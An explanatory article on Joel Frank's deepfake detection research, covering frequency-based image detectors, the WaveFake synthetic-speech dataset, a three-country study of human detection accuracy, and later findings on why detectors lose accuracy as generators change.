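# Joel Frank on detecting deepfakes: human judgement, automated detection and misuse

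## Who is Joel Frank, and what problem does he work on?

Joel Frank is a computer security researcher who worked on detecting deepfakes at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text produced by a machine-learning model, and deepfakes are synthetic media realistic enough to pass as real photographs or recordings. Frank and his colleagues wrote four papers on the subject between 2020 and 2023. They built programs that detect synthetic images and voices, tested how well such programs detect unfamiliar fakes, and measured how well ordinary people recognise fakes without a program.

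Joel Frank argues that people cannot reliably spot a good deepfake, so society needs detectors, which are programs that judge from the content alone whether media is real or synthetic. Synthetic media is produced by models called generators, and detectors lose accuracy as these models change.

Frank was initially more confident in detectors. In a July 2020 press release from Ruhr University Bochum, *Recognising fake images using frequency analysis*, he said the team assumed that the traces it had found would always expose a machine-made image.

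### Career and papers

Frank belonged to the Chair for Systems Security, Thorsten Holz's research group. On the chair's website, Ruhr University Bochum names him and Thorsten Eisenhofer as contacts for research on machine learning and security. That research covers both attacks on learning systems, such as poisoning their training data, and the use of machine learning to detect threats. Frank's other papers, listed in the bibliography *Joel Frank*, include work on a tool that checks smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), a method that traces software crashes to their cause, and audio that attackers have manipulated to fool speech recognition.

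Frank had apparently left the group by 2023, when Ruhr University Bochum's article *This is how artificially generated images reveal their true colours* referred to him as a former colleague of Jonas Ricker, a doctoral researcher who specialises in fake images. Frank's views are on record mainly in the papers and in the 2020 press release. When the last of the papers reached a conference in May 2024, two articles quoted his co-authors rather than him. Koltermann (2024), in *New results in AI research*, quoted Holz and Lea Schönherr, and the Bochum security research cluster CASA, in *New Findings from AI Research*, quoted Holz and Ricker.

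The four papers are:

- Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, looked for traces of the generator in an image's frequency spectrum, a description of how much slow and fast variation the image contains. They presented the work at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.
- Frank and Holz (2021), in *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, rebuilt a "universal" image detector that Wang and colleagues had published in 2020. They wanted to know whether it really recognised images from generators that were absent from its training data.
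- Frank and Schönherr (2021), in *WaveFake*, published a collection of synthetic speech so that other researchers could develop voice detectors. It holds 117,985 clips, about 196 hours of audio, in English and Japanese. They presented it at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference.
- Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023), in *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, asked about 3,000 people in the United States, Germany and China to tell real media from synthetic media, and found that most of them were guessing. The study appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

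Frank and his co-authors chose subjects to fill gaps they saw in earlier research. Image forensics had concentrated on the visible picture, so the 2020 team examined frequencies. Most work on detectors dealt with images, so Frank and Schönherr turned to sound. Schönherr said in Ruhr University Bochum's *Identifying fake voice recordings* that no such data set for audio deepfakes had existed. The human study came last, after many groups had built detectors but few had checked how convincing people found the fakes. Earlier studies of human judgement often covered one type of media and used small samples.

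Unlike the other works, the reproduction introduced no new method. Frank and Holz rebuilt the detector from its published description, at first without reading the original code, so that they would meet the same obstacles as anyone else who wanted to use it. They confirmed the main trends but found that results on some test sets varied noticeably between training runs. This variation is awkward for a security tool, because a user has only one copy of the detector and cannot average over several.

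### How generators make images and voices

When Frank began this work, the dominant image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which date from 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator tries to distinguish them from real photographs. Ricker compares them to a counterfeiter and the police. At first the generator produces random pixels, which the discriminator can easily identify. The generator then uses the discriminator's output to make its next images more convincing, and the discriminator adjusts in turn. After enough rounds, the generator can turn a list of random numbers into a face that belongs to no real person. Frank, Herbert and colleagues note in their survey of the field that StyleGAN, a family of GANs, was the first to produce photorealistic portraits.

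Diffusion models work differently, and from 2022 they largely replaced GANs for images. Training starts with a real photograph and adds a little random noise at a time until, after a few hundred steps, no trace of the picture remains. The model learns to undo this process one step at a time. Given enough examples, a network can learn to make a noisy picture slightly less noisy, which is much easier than predicting a whole photograph from pure noise. To create a new image, the user gives the model fresh noise, and the model removes noise step by step until a picture appears. Early diffusion models were slow because they needed many steps.

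Training on pairs of images and captions lets a diffusion model follow a written description, so the user no longer needs any skill in image editing. Ricker told Ruhr University Bochum that until shortly before 2023 only large companies such as Google and OpenAI could train good diffusion models, and that they mostly kept them closed. Stable Diffusion then let anyone with moderately powerful hardware run a capable model on their own computer. The change of method mattered at least as much for detection as the change in access, because a diffusion model doesn't necessarily leave the same traces as a GAN. Ricker reported that the frequency method from 2020 was already less accurate on diffusion images.

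Synthetic speech usually comes from a text-to-speech system made of two models. The first turns written text into a Mel spectrogram, and the second, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into sound. A spectrogram is a chart that shows how much energy a recording has at each frequency over time. To compute one, a program cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, typically about 20 milliseconds long, and measures the frequencies in each.

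The Mel version spaces the frequencies according to human hearing, which separates low tones more finely than high ones. Frank and Schönherr give the standard conversion, in which a frequency of *f* hertz becomes

m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700).

On this scale, the step from 100 to 200 hertz covers about 133 units, while the one from 5,000 to 5,100 hertz covers only about 20. The chart therefore has less detail at high frequencies, where people hear less well. The vocoder has to fill in the missing detail. Its small errors at high frequencies are unlikely to bother a listener, but a program that measures those frequencies directly may detect them.

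This is why most of WaveFake consists of vocoder output. Frank and Schönherr converted real recordings to Mel spectrograms and used each vocoder to turn these back into audio. This let them compare a real clip with several synthetic versions of the same sentence, so any difference came from the vocoder and not from the words or the speaker. They also included one set of new sentences spoken by a complete text-to-speech system, which is closer to what a fraudster would use.

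### What a detector does

A detector is itself a machine-learning model, usually a classifier like those that sort photographs into cats and dogs. Its developers train it on many examples correctly labelled real or synthetic, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. It then gives each new file a score, and the user picks a threshold and treats any file that scores above it as synthetic.

Frank and Holz rebuilt a detector that Wang and colleagues had trained on 720,000 images. Half were photographs, and half came from a single GAN design, ProGAN, in 20 versions that each produced a different kind of scene or object. Wang and colleagues then tested the detector on 11 sources of synthetic or manipulated images, ten of which had not been used in training. The ability to handle such unfamiliar material is called generalisation. A detector needs this ability to be useful outside the laboratory,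 because a forger can choose a generator that the developers never saw.

Every detector makes two kinds of error, missing fakes and flagging real media, and adjusting its threshold to reduce one increases the other. The second kind is easy to underestimate. Suppose a detector misses 5% of fakes and flags 5% of real recordings, and a platform runs it on 1,000 recordings, one of which is fake. It will probably catch the fake, but it will also flag about 50 real recordings. An error rate that looks good in a balanced test can therefore be too high where most media is real.

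Test data is another difficulty. In a passage quoted in Biometric Update's *A new idea to fight voice deepfakes from Ruhr University Bochum researchers*, Frank and Schönherr acknowledged that harmless recordings are plentiful but recordings from real attacks are hard to obtain. Researchers therefore use substitutes to estimate how well detectors perform. Frank and Schönherr thought their substitutes were reasonable because attackers were already using off-the-shelf image generators and would probably do the same with voices. That argument is plausible for ordinary criminals but weaker for governments and intelligence agencies, which can build their own generators.

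Security researchers also have to expect an opponent to react. A GAN already contains a detector, its discriminator, so a forger who obtains a published detector can in principle train a new generator to get past it. Frank and Schönherr asked whether publishing detection research feeds this "arms race". They sided with the prevailing view in computer security, that withholding research does more harm than releasing it, and made their data, code and trained models public. The 2020 team had also released its code. Schönherr later described automated detection to Koltermann as "a race against time", because media from newly developed generators is increasingly hard to recognise automatically.

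### The misuse behind the research

WaveFake opens with a fraud in which criminals used a synthetic voice to pose as the chief executive of a company in the United Kingdom, and the company lost $243,000. The human study cites the same case. Fake voices deserve attention because an employee who recognises the boss on the phone has little reason to ask for further proof. Fake phone calls are also hard to detect automatically, because the clearest differences Frank and Schönherr found between real and synthetic speech are at high frequencies, most of which a conventional telephone line cuts off.

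One incident doesn't show how common such fraud is, and WaveFake presents it as one example among several. The others include further impersonation attempts, interference with opposition movements and online harassment. Schönherr later told Koltermann that the next generation of phishing e-mails, which trick people into giving up money or passwords, could be tailored to each recipient.

The main political example in the human study is a fake video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, appeared to tell his forces to surrender. Such a video needs to convince some soldiers for only a few hours to do damage, so a detector may identify it too late. Holz described a slower effect in 2024, when he warned that synthetic media could easily sway political opinion before the European and American elections. Ricker pointed to fake social media profiles, which people already use in large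 numbers to influence public opinion, and to pornography that pastes a person's face onto someone else's body.

In a well-known case from Gabon, by contrast, the video may well have been genuine. Critics called a recording of the president, Ali Bongo, a deepfake, without proof. Soldiers who attempted a coup in January 2019 then cited the video among their reasons. This could happen without anyone making a deepfake, because people knew such fakes were possible and already distrusted the government. Ricker told Ruhr University Bochum that any image can now be disputed, including images used as evidence in court.

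A detector helps less against this kind of doubt than against a fake. Traces of a known generator are evidence that a video is synthetic, but if the detector finds none, the video may be real or may come from a generator the detector wasn't trained on. People who already suspect a forgery can always choose the second explanation.

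## Can people tell synthetic media from real media?

Frank and his co-authors have good evidence that the average untrained person does little better than guess on well-made deepfakes. Some people do better, and accuracy also depends heavily on the fakes shown, including which generator made them. In some later studies, people recognised more than 80% of synthetic faces, and several short training courses have raised accuracy further.

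### The three-country study

Frank and colleagues ran their online survey between June and September 2022. They preregistered it, filing the design and planned analysis before collecting any answers so that readers could spot later changes. A panel company recruited 3,002 people. The team removed anyone who had taken an unusually short or long time, or had given every item the same rating. That left 2,609 participants: 822 in the United States, 875 in Germany and 912 in China.

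Each participant judged one type of media. Those assigned to audio or text received 15 real and 15 synthetic items, and those assigned to images received 16 of each. They rated every item on a scale from -3 (definitely non-human) to +3 (definitely human), with 0 for unsure. They knew that the set contained real and synthetic items, but not that the split was even.

The fakes were good for their time. The team generated speech by combining the text-to-speech model Tacotron 2 with the vocoder HiFi-GAN. The faces were StyleGAN2 images from an earlier study, in which researchers had screened them for visible flaws and matched each with a similar real photograph. For text, the team gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 the headline and summary of a real news story and had it write the article. The screening makes the faces harder to identify as fake than typical StyleGAN2 images, but a forger would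 presumably also discard flawed ones.

Pure guessing would give an average accuracy of 50%. The participants scored:

| | USA | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 50.57% | 59.15% | 51.73% |
| Images | 48.58% | 45.90% | 49.93% |
| Text | 51.50% | 54.48% | 52.45% |

The spread of scores suggests that the average near 50% does not hide a mixture of experts and people who are easily fooled. If everyone had flipped a coin for each of 30 items, the standard deviation would have been about 9 percentage points. In eight of the nine groups it was between 9 and 12 points, which leaves little room for large differences in skill.

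German audio was the exception, at 14 points. Frank and colleagues suspected that the German synthetic speech was worse, because it sounded more "robotic" and noisier to them than the rest, but they had no data to confirm this. German audio was also the only condition in which age mattered much. Their statistical model predicted that the youngest Germans would judge about 69% of clips correctly and the oldest about 51%. The team concluded that a person's background affects detection only while fakes still have noticeable flaws.

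The paper's conclusion calls synthetic media indistinguishable from real media. Holz more cautiously told Koltermann that distinguishing them was "difficult, although not yet impossible", which fits the German audio and text results better.

The sample also had gaps. Only 2.5% of the Chinese participants were 65 or older, and two thirds were highly educated. The team didn't know which devices people used, and cheap speakers could hide faults in synthetic speech that headphones would reveal.

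### Saying "real" too often

German participants rated 70.86% of the real faces as human-made, but they also rated 78.64% of the synthetic faces as human-made. They were therefore right about at most 21.36% of the fakes, a figure that includes "unsure" answers. Since half the images were real, their overall accuracy was at most about (70.86 + 21.36) / 2 = 46%.

The same sum can be written as

accuracy = 50 + (R − F) / 2,

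where R is the percentage of real items that people call real and F is the percentage of fakes that they call real. Someone who calls everything real has R = F = 100 and scores 50%. Someone who calls everything fake has R = F = 0 and also scores 50%. The overall tendency to say "real" is a response bias, and it has no effect on accuracy in a balanced test. Only the gap between R and F shows whether people can discriminate.

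In the image test, American participants rated 74% of real faces and 78% of synthetic faces as real, while Chinese participants rated 61% of each as real. The Americans were much more likely to rate a face as real, but the two groups were almost equally accurate.

The gap was negative for the German participants, so the synthetic faces looked slightly more real to them than the photographs did. Other researchers have seen this effect and call it hyperrealism. One explanation, which Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, is that GANs tend to produce faces close to the human average, which seem familiar, and that people mistake this familiarity for a sign of a real face.

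Participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Those who scored higher were better at recognising fakes in all three media, but worse at recognising real items. People with more general trust in others showed the reverse pattern. Response bias also helps to explain these results, which do not require any difference in what people saw or heard. A reflective person may doubt more of everything, which raises the score on fakes and lowers it on real media, and a trusting person may doubt less. For audio, the estimated effects of cognitive reflection were +0.17 on fakes and -0.14 on real clips, so they nearly cancelled out.

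This undermines the common advice to "be more sceptical". Suppose someone follows it and becomes ten percentage points more likely to call any image fake. Among 1,000 images, 20 of them synthetic, this person will catch two more fakes but also reject 98 more real photographs. To be useful, advice has to widen the gap between R and F, which means teaching people a difference they can perceive.

People may be growing more suspicious without becoming more accurate. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compared listeners with those in a similar study from 2021. Accuracy on fake audio barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The newer study used fakes from better generators, so greater suspicion may have kept accuracy on fakes steady even though they were harder to detect.

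### Newer images, voices and video

Frank and colleagues wrote that their conclusions would become outdated, because diffusion models were replacing GANs while the survey was running. Reviews of the wider literature give similar averages. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), earlier titled *As good as chance*, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.54%, with 62.08% for audio, 57.31% for video, 53.16% for images and 52.00% for text. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found an accuracy of 56.1% for still faces across 36 studies, which is reliably above chance, though results varied widely between studies.

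Part of this variation comes from the generator, and fakes from newer generators aren't always harder to detect. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), including Holz, showed 524 people real faces and faces from one of five generators. Before any training, participants who saw one image at a time judged about 57% correctly when the fakes came from StyleGAN2 and 65% when they came from its successor, StyleGAN3. Accuracy was almost 89% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion model from 2024. For the image generator in GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it was 75% in one group and 82% in another.

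The paper attributes this to the kind of mistake each generator makes. Images from Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 often look too polished, which people notice at a glance, while StyleGAN's errors tend to be in small details such as skin texture. The three-country study had used the generator that turned out to be the hardest of these five to detect.

A larger data set, from 1,667 people, supports the same conclusion. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports human accuracy of 85.7% on real portraits and 84.7% on synthetic ones. The figures appear to come from a web experiment that *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes, in which people judged portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 one at a time. Here R is about 86 and F is about 15, and response bias alone could not produce that gap.

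Other results are much less encouraging. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) tested 165 people on a deliberately difficult set that paired real pictures with images from the generator Midjourney, and their accuracy was 54%. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a study using images of landscapes, buildings and interiors, in which accuracy fell substantially for more advanced generators.

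The choice of images probably explains much of the conflict. Guo and colleagues used the generators' output without retouching it, whereas Pavão curated his. A forger who needs only one convincing picture can make a hundred and keep the best, so Pavão's number is the better guide to a careful attack. Guo's is the better guide to the many synthetic pictures that people post without much thought.

Listeners still do better than chance with voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial service from ElevenLabs. When 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or synthetic, they correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones. Longer clips made the task easier. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports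 that many studies find accuracies between 60% and 80%, but also cites one in which students recognised a clone of their own professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time.

People are better at recognising cloned speech when they can compare it with a real recording. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested Qwen3-TTS, a recent speech generator, by asking listeners to choose the real recording from a pair. They chose the clone in 27.0% or 35.6% of rounds, depending on the cloning method. If the clones had been indistinguishable from real recordings, the figure would have been 50%. The clones copied the voice but not the background sounds or the changes of pace and emotion in natural speech. However, someone who answers a fraudulent phone call has no real recording to compare it with.

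All these listeners knew that some voices were fake, as did the participants in the three-country study. Frank and colleagues speculated that people would do worse in daily life, where nobody warns them. In a second experiment, closer to that situation, Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning synthetic voices. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. For two different people with similar voices the figure was 11%, so listeners weren't simply answering "same person" to every pair.

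People detect fakes more easily in video than in still images, at least when the fakes are imperfect. University of Florida (2026) reports that participants did no better than chance on still faces but beat automated detectors on video. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, likewise found that 200 people outperformed 95 detectors.

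The advantage shrinks with current generators. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 made with Google's Veo 3 and two other systems. Overall accuracy was 60%. People recognised 79% of the clips animated from a still image as synthetic, but only 43% of those made from a written description alone. The 43% figure is based on six clips, so a different selection could change it considerably.

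### Talent and training

Some people have an unusual gift for recognising faces, and psychologists call them super-recognisers. Gray and colleagues tested whether the gift extends to synthetic faces from StyleGAN3. Without training, super-recognisers caught 41% of the fakes and ordinary participants caught 31%. To separate discrimination from response bias, the researchers calculated

d′ = z(H) − z(A),

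where H is the share of fakes that people correctly call fake, A is the share of real faces that they wrongly call fake, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means no discrimination, and a negative value means that fakes look more real than photographs. Super-recognisers scored 0.02, which is indistinguishable from guessing, and ordinary participants scored -0.49.

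Other groups first had about five minutes of training, in which they saw typical artifacts, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and practised on ten faces. Super-recognisers then caught 64% of fakes, and ordinary participants caught 51%, up from 31% without training. The ordinary participants' d′ rose only to -0.07, which is about chance level. They no longer judged fakes to be real more often than real faces, but they still couldn't tell the two apart. Only the trained super-recognisers, with a d′ of 0.74, performed clearly above chance.

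Although super-recognisers have an advantage, some ordinary participants outperformed them in another study, described in UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026).

Untrained participants in the study by Guo and colleagues did far better on StyleGAN3 faces than those in the study by Gray and colleagues. One likely reason is that Gray and colleagues excluded faces with hats or glasses. Guo and colleagues found that more than half of the StyleGAN3 faces with glasses had frames whose left and right sides didn't match.

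A different method has produced the largest gains. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) had 45 participants rate about 100 faces for qualities such as symmetry, attractiveness and memorability, and learn which faces were synthetic. The researchers didn't point out artifacts, and participants had to work out for themselves how the qualities related to whether a face was synthetic. On new faces, average accuracy at picking the one synthetic face out of three rose from 40% to 80%, and every participant improved. In *People can learn to spot AI faces*, the researchers report that a Canadian laboratory obtained equally strong results. But they used only StyleGAN3, and they don't yet know whether the skill lasts or carries over to other generators.

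Guo and colleagues did teach people to look for artifacts, and found that the benefit can last. They gave some participants general training that covered all five generators and others a shorter course on the one generator they would face. Five months later, 342 of them took another test, and accuracy hadn't fallen significantly. The study doesn't show whether the skill carries over to an unfamiliar generator, because each participant saw fakes from only one generator, which both courses had covered. The general course reduced accuracy in one case, from 88.0% to 81.2% among participants who judged single images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, largely because they began to call real photographs fake. The specific course raised accuracy on the same task from 89.4% to 97.4%.

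Training can improve people's accuracy without making them more suspicious. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson with many examples. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because the analysts became better at recognising real images. With so few participants, the size of the gain on real images is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 27.7 points. Kamali and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which written checklists, without examples or feedback, produced no significant improvement.

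The results are weaker for sound and video. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief practice changed listeners' brain activity but not their ability to tell voices apart. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, had 110 people judge two sets of 40 older deepfake and real videos, told them the right answer after each one, and then showed them the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one set and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the other, so people still misjudged almost a third of the videos after seeing the answers. They also overestimated their accuracy by about 12 points.

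People identify synthetic faces best after practising on images from a known generator. Someone who sees a suspicious picture online rarely knows which generator made it or whether the training covered that generator.

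## How do his detectors work, and why do they age?

The detector that Frank and his colleagues built in 2020 relied on a trace that GANs leave when they enlarge an image. It was almost perfect on the GANs of that time but much less accurate on generators that work differently. Later detectors have the same weakness because they learn the traces of the generators in their training data, and new generators leave different ones.

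### From pixels to frequencies

In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, the team rewrote each image as a sum of waves. Slow waves describe smooth areas such as a clear sky, and fast waves describe edges and fine texture. The team used the discrete cosine transform, which is also part of JPEG compression. For a greyscale image N pixels wide and M pixels high, the transform is

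D(j, k) = w(j) · w(k) · Σ I(x, y) · cos[π(x + ½)j / N] · cos[π(y + ½)k / M],

where I(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y, the sum runs over all pixels, and w is a scaling factor. D(j, k) measures how much a pattern with j half-waves across the image and k half-waves down it contributes to the picture. D(0, 0) depends only on the average brightness. At the largest values of j and k, the pattern switches between light and dark at almost every pixel.

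Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so most of the photograph's power is at low frequencies. Earlier research found that the average power of natural images at frequency f falls roughly as 1/f^α, with α close to 2, so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power. The team averaged the spectra of 10,000 photographs of faces and found this smooth decline. The average spectrum of 10,000 StyleGAN faces had too much energy at high frequencies and a regular grid across it. Spectra of dog pictures from four different GANs often showed a grid too, so the fault wasn't specific to one model.

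### Where the grid comes from

The StyleGAN in this study turned 100 numbers into more than a million pixels by repeatedly doubling the size of a small representation. Each doubling has to fill in missing pixels, and the simplest way to do that is to copy the nearest existing pixel.

A small calculation, separate from the paper's experiments, shows why copying pixels leaves a trace. Suppose the brightness of a row of pixels follows a wave with a period of four pixels: 1, 0, −1, 0. Copying each pixel produces a staircase: 1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0. This staircase is the sum of two smooth waves. The wanted wave has a period of eight pixels and a strength of 0.92. The unwanted wave has a period of about 2.7 pixels and a strength of 0.38, about 41% of the wanted wave's strength.

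Designers can weaken the unwanted copy with a filter that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The filter [1, 2, 1] gives the pixel twice the weight of each neighbour. It keeps 85% of the slow wave but only 15% of the fast one, which reduces the unwanted copy to 7% of the wanted wave. The wider filter [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] reduces it to 1%. A real generator doubles the image many times and processes it in between, so its traces are more complicated.

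The team tested the explanation by training three versions of StyleGAN on photographs of bedrooms, changing only the filter each used to enlarge its images. Heavier filters produced smoother spectra, which fits the explanation.

### How well it worked

The first classifier was deliberately simple. It gave each input a weight, added up the weighted inputs and compared the total with a threshold. The team trained it on 20,000 images, half of them StyleGAN faces, and tested it on another 10,000. It classified 75.78% of the test images correctly when its inputs were pixels and 100% when they were frequencies.

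The same method was less accurate on the bedrooms:

| Enlargement method | Accuracy on pixels | Accuracy on frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 74.77% | 98.24% |
| Copying, then [1, 2, 1] | 62.13% | 85.96% |
| Copying, then [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] | 52.64% | 84.20% |

The heavier filter explains only a little of the fall in accuracy from 100% to 84.20%. With StyleGAN's usual [1, 2, 1] filter, accuracy on the bedrooms was already down to 85.96%. The team attributes this to the bedroom images' lower resolution. They were 256 pixels wide, compared with 1,024 for the faces, so they needed two fewer doublings and contained fewer artifacts. A small neural network could still separate real from synthetic bedrooms perfectly in all three cases.

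Another small network identified which of four GANs, if any, had made a picture. It was right for 99.64% of clean bedroom images. When the team applied JPEG compression to about half of the test images, accuracy fell to 71.86%, and random noise reduced it to 48.99%. Training on similarly damaged images raised these figures to 94.83% and 89.56% respectively. The team acknowledges that attackers can also alter a fake to get it past a detector.

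### The forecast and its first test

In 2020, Frank told Ruhr University Bochum that the artifacts "will always tell us" whether an image is a deepfake, and he called them a structural problem of all deep learning algorithms. The paper more cautiously argued that the method would remain usable because it relied on a fundamental property of "today's GANs", which all turn a small representation into a large image.

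A GAN could avoid enlargement only by working at full size throughout. The team thought this infeasible for the foreseeable future because StyleGAN already had 26.2 million parameters. They also tried to train a GAN to produce natural spectra, using either a penalty or a second discriminator, but both methods either had no effect or made training collapse.

This is a good argument that GANs will keep enlarging images, but it doesn't show that enlargement must leave a usable trace. The team's own filters had already weakened the trace. The argument also doesn't cover generators other than GANs.

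Frank and Holz tested the method harder a year later, in their reproduction study. They trained a frequency classifier and an ordinary image classifier on ProGAN images, then tested both on the study's 11 sources. They measured average precision, which is based on the detector's ranking of the test images from most to least suspicious. For each fake, you take the share of images up to that point in the ranking that are fake, then average these shares. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores about 50 when half the images are fake.

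Without blurring or compression of the training images, the frequency classifier averaged 76.1 and the ordinary classifier 91.2. The best mix of blurring and compression raised the frequency classifier's average to 82.4. The comparison somewhat favoured the ordinary classifier, which had already learned from a large collection of photographs, while the frequency classifier started from scratch.

The frequency classifier did slightly better than the ordinary one on the five unseen GANs, averaging 88.4 against 86.1. It did much worse on the other five unseen sources, which included face-swapped videos and programs that brighten or enlarge photographs, averaging 58.8 against 94.5. So the paper's claim about GANs held up fairly well, but Frank's broader claim about all deep learning did not.

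Frank and Holz also trained detectors on the newer StyleGAN2, and these generalised worse than detectors trained on ProGAN. They suspected that ProGAN, as an older model, had more in common with the mostly older generators in the test. They warned that developers might have to update their training data continuously to keep up with new generators.

### The same problem with voices

Frank and Schönherr used WaveFake to compare two kinds of voice detector. The simpler kind fits one statistical distribution to the real clips and another to the fakes. For a new clip X, it calculates

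Λ(X) = log p(X | real) − log p(X | fake),

so a high value suggests a real recording. The other kind, RawNet2, is a neural network that works directly on the sound wave. They measured both by the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags real recordings. A rate of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

When each detector learned from only one vocoder, the statistical models generalised better than the networks. The best statistical model had an average error rate of 0.062 across ten test sets, while the best network averaged 0.258. One network, trained on English clips from the vocoder Parallel WaveGAN, had an error rate of 0.999 on Japanese clips from the same type of vocoder, so it ranked real and synthetic speech almost entirely the wrong way round. The statistical model trained on the same English clips had an error rate of 0.042.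 The network had presumably learned something about the speaker or the recording that didn't apply to the Japanese clips.

Training on six vocoders at once lowered the best network's average error rate to 4.0%, slightly better than the best statistical model's 5.8%. But the networks' averages were as high as 24.1%, depending on which vocoder was missing from the training data. Even the best network had an error rate of about 13% on one vocoder, which Frank and Schönherr called unacceptable in real life.

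They also simulated phone calls. Although a phone line removes most high frequencies, the statistical models' error rates stayed below 0.01, while those of some networks exceeded 0.9. This is encouraging for the simpler statistical models, but a simulation with two speakers can't show how well they would perform on real fraudulent calls.

In the supplement to WaveFake, Frank and Schönherr defend publishing this research by arguing that "security through obscurity" does not work, because attackers eventually adapt to any defence. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle from nineteenth-century cryptography, which holds that an encryption system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Their modern example is Google's Project Zero, a team that reports software flaws to the vendor and publishes the details after 90 days.

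The comparison with encryption is imperfect because a secret key still protects a published cipher, while a published detector has no equivalent. Software vendors can also fix a flaw before its details are published, but nobody can fix a detector permanently. The point about adaptation is more convincing, since new generators have made detectors less accurate even when nobody designed the generators to do so.

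### Diffusion models and other lost cues

*Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (Ricker, Damm and colleagues, 2022) tested how well GAN detectors work on diffusion images. Holz and Asja Fischer worked on both this paper and the 2020 one. The team used five GANs and five diffusion models, all trained on bedroom photographs so that subject matter couldn't explain any difference in the results.

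They set the detectors to flag no more than 1% of real images. The best detector then caught 99.7% of GAN images but only 25.7% of diffusion images. Its AUC on diffusion images was 91.4%. AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real image, so guessing gives 50%. A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most fakes when users tolerate few false alarms.

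Detectors retrained on diffusion images recognised new images from the same models almost perfectly. They also generalised better than detectors trained on GAN images. A detector trained on images from all five diffusion models caught 94.26% of GAN images, while one trained on images from all five GANs caught only 26.34% of diffusion images. Ricker and colleagues think GAN artifacts are so prominent that a detector trained on them learns little else.

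They also repeated the simple frequency test from 2020. Its average accuracy was 90.9% on GANs and 63.1% on diffusion models. Four of the five diffusion models left almost no grid, although they also contain enlargement steps, which should produce one according to the structural argument. Enlargement alone is evidently not enough. The fifth model, latent diffusion, did leave a grid. This design, which is behind Stable Diffusion, creates a small compressed image and expands it with a separate network. Ricker and colleagues suggest that the grid could arise because that network is trained against a discriminator, as in a GAN.

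Images from diffusion models had too little energy at high frequencies, unlike those from most of the GANs, which had too much. A rule that treats excess high frequencies as suspicious would therefore miss the diffusion images. Ricker and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the training objective, which gives relatively little weight to the final denoising steps, where the model adds fine detail.

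Detectors have lost other cues. Blood flow slightly changes the colour of a person's face with every heartbeat, and some video detectors treat a missing pulse as a sign of a fake. Scimex's *The tell-tale heart* describes how Peter Eisert and colleagues at Humboldt University in Berlin swapped faces between real videos and found a realistic pulse in the results. The swapping process had unintentionally copied small variations in skin tone from the original footage along with the facial movements. The pattern of blood flow across different parts of the face was still unrealistic, and Eisert suggests that future detectors check this pattern.

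### Detectors on current generators

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent video detectors on 271 real and 2,420 synthetic clips, each showing one person speaking in public. The fakes came from seven current generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. The detectors' AUC ranged from 75.6% to 94.3% on an older style of test, made up of face swaps and animated faces, but only from 44.0% to 69.7% on the new clips. The detector that had scored 94.3% fell to 49.8%. People recognised only 52.6% of the new fakes.

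Part of this fall reflects old training data. All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of videos with manipulated faces, whereas the new generators create the whole scene. Retraining might recover much of the loss, as it did for diffusion images, but a user who downloads one of these detectors today gets the old version. Shykula and colleagues also tested two of the detectors on open and closed generators. Both had AUCs more than 22 points lower on closed commercial models than on models anyone can download.

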